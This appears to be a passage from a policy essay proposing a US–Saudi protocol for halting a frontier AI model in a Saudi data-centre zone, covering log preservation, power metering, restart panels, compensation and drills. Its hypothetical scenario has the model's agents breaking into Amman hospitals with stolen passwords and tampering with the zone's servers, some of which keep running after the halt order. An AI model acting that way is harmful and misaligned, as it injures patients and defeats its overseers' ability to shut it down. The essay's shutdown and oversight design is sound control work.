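The developer should continuously copy its logs, encrypted, to storage that the model cannot change, so that a power cut does not destroy evidence. It could split the decryption key between the two governments so that neither could read the logs alone. After a halt, the developer would also preserve the weights, but neither government would receive them.

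Riyadh could check the physical stop without seeing any secrets. Meters between the chips and all their power sources would show whether anything was still running, even on diesel or batteries. Inspectors could confirm the readings on site. The technology exists, so the main difficulty is getting both governments to accept the inspectors.

A meter near Riyadh cannot detect activity at the second training site. The evaluators embedded at the developer's head office could check the job records there and confirm that nobody had resumed the run. The developer would also sign a list of every site holding the weights and face penalties for leaving one out.

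### Restart and compensation

After 72 hours, each government would have to renew the halt with written reasons or let it lapse. If the model had caused real harm, the halt would instead continue until the developer had explained the cause and submitted evidence of a fix. Both governments would have 14 days to respond. A panel of three experts, chosen when the zone opened, would then decide whether to lift the halt, based only on whether the danger remained. That would prevent either government from demanding an unrelated concession, as Castro did when he cut off Guantanamo's water.

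Riyadh or Washington may not accept a panel that could overrule a government on its own territory. They could instead make the panel's decision advisory and publish it, which would still make an unreasonable refusal embarrassing.

Compensation should depend on whether the person who ordered the halt had reasonable grounds at the time, even if the alarm later proved false. Otherwise a duty officer would hesitate to order a halt, knowing that the whole zone's chips would cost about $26 million a day to rent. A government that halted the zone without reasonable grounds would pay that amount for each day of the halt. A developer that had withheld a warning would bear its own losses and contribute to the victims' losses. Technicians and suppliers who followed a valid order would be immune from claims.

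### Drills

The duty officers could test the contact list and the signing keys every month, without warning. Once or twice a year, the developer would actually stop some of the zone's chips. Stopping 5% of them for an hour would cost about $54,000 in rental value, which is too little to justify skipping the test.

The drills should include failures that an easy rehearsal would leave out, such as an engineer's credentials not working, a false order, or a generator starting when the crew expects it to stay off. Operators should repeat the drills whenever they add a data hall. At least one drill should end with a restart, because people could make mistakes both in restoring 500 MW safely and in agreeing that it may be restored.

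### The hypothetical zone with a protocol

Suppose agents using the zone's deployed model have broken into hospitals in Amman and interfered with some of the zone's servers. The times below are illustrative and assume the parties have practised the protocol.

| Time after the alarm | Action |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The developer's monitoring flags agents using stolen passwords at Jordanian hospitals |
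| 0:30 | Engineers in California cannot show that the alarm is false. The developer warns Washington and Riyadh, and Riyadh warns Jordan |
| 0:45 | The US duty officer signs an order to halt the model at every site and suspend the training run. The developer verifies it by calling back |
| 0:55 | The operator cuts outside access to the zone. Agents on rented machines elsewhere can no longer use the model there |
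| 1:05 | Engineers save a checkpoint, end the training run and stop the model's other copies. A fifth of the zone's servers do not respond |
| 1:25 | With those servers still running, Saudi Arabia uses its fallback and sends a crew to the switchgear |
| 1:55 | The grid supply, generators and batteries are off, and the meters at the chips read zero |
| 6:00 | Evaluators confirm that the model is not running at the second site. The operator seals the logs |
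| Day 3 | The developer identifies the cause, and the halt continues because the model has caused harm |
| Day 10 | The developer submits its evidence that it has removed the agents and fixed the flaw |
| Day 14 | Both governments approve. Training resumes in steps |
| Day 20 | The deployed model returns, starting with essential users |

The hospitals would still need to remove any malicious software the agents had planted. The protocol also does nothing until someone raises an alarm, and OpenAI took nine days to notice what its agents were doing to Hugging Face. A published contact point would at least let a Jordanian hospital report the attack to someone obliged to investigate whether it came from the zone.

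### The same emergency without one

The developer would probably still stop most of the model quickly without an order, since it would not want to be responsible for deaths in a hospital. Its engineers might end the training run and shut down four-fifths of the deployed model within an hour or two of the alarm.

To stop the remaining servers, the developer would have to ask the building's owner to cut the power, and the owner would want to know who would pay if the request was a mistake or a forgery. Meanwhile, the US government might be drafting a letter to a company that was already trying to comply. When the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's models in June, the written directive came more than four hours after the phone call, even though that order required no action by a foreign government.

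Without an agreed protocol, the Saudi government might first hear of the attack from Jordan. Its lawyers would then ask whether the attack counted as a "national emergency", and American diplomats might hesitate to invite Saudi crews into a zone they had spent months protecting from entry. If the utility opened the grid breaker, backup generators could start, and the last servers could easily run for most of a day. An official watching only the grid meter would wrongly report that the model was off.

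The restart might take even longer. There would be no prior agreement on what evidence was enough to resume, so the Saudi security services could ask for the logs, and then the weights. If the whole zone stayed closed, each extra week would cost the developer roughly $180 million in idle chips. In this example the protocol saves hours on the stop and possibly weeks on the restart, but those estimates depend heavily on how cooperative the two governments are.

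### Objections to an advance agreement

The Saudi government could invent an emergency and use the fallback as leverage over Washington. It could already gain similar leverage by prolonging a fire inspection. The protocol would make a pretext harder to sustain, because Saudi Arabia would have to name the trigger, show evidence within days and pay if it had no reasonable grounds. The protocol would not stop a government that had decided to break the agreement. The United States would then have to rely on the same pressure it has now, including the kingdom's need for more chips, and the developer would have to rely on its second site.

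False alarms are a more ordinary danger. Halting the whole zone for one day each year would lose about 0.3% of its annual computing time, which the developer could tolerate. Customers might suffer more, especially any who had no substitute, and after several false alarms staff would be slower to act on a real one. Starting with the least disruptive step would reduce both problems. Often the operator could cut off one group of agents while engineers checked the logs, without interrupting the training run.

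Washington may refuse to tell Riyadh why it wants a model stopped, particularly if the evidence came from spying. Under the nuclear convention, states mainly have to share facts that help other states protect themselves. By that standard, Washington would need to tell Riyadh what was under attack and how to stop it, but not how the model worked. The halt order to the developer could give the full reasons in a sealed section that only Washington and the company could read. Withholding the reasons from Riyadh would be harder to defend when renewing a halt, after Saudi ministries had lost a service for three days. Evaluators approved by both governments could read the evidence and confirm that it met the trigger, although intelligence agencies seldom like such arrangements. Riyadh would also have secrets to protect, since the logs might contain its ministries' questions to the model.

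A halt in one zone could also push the run to another country. The protocol binds the developer and names the model, so the developer would breach it by loading the checkpoint there. It cannot bind a thief who has the weights or a rival that trains a similar model elsewhere. Developers might also avoid hosts that insist on a protocol. To discourage this, Saudi Arabia could offer hub status only to operators that sign, and Washington could make a tested protocol a condition of its chip licences. Licence conditions would not work everywhere, because the approved companies and agencies in the UAE no longer need a licence for each shipment.
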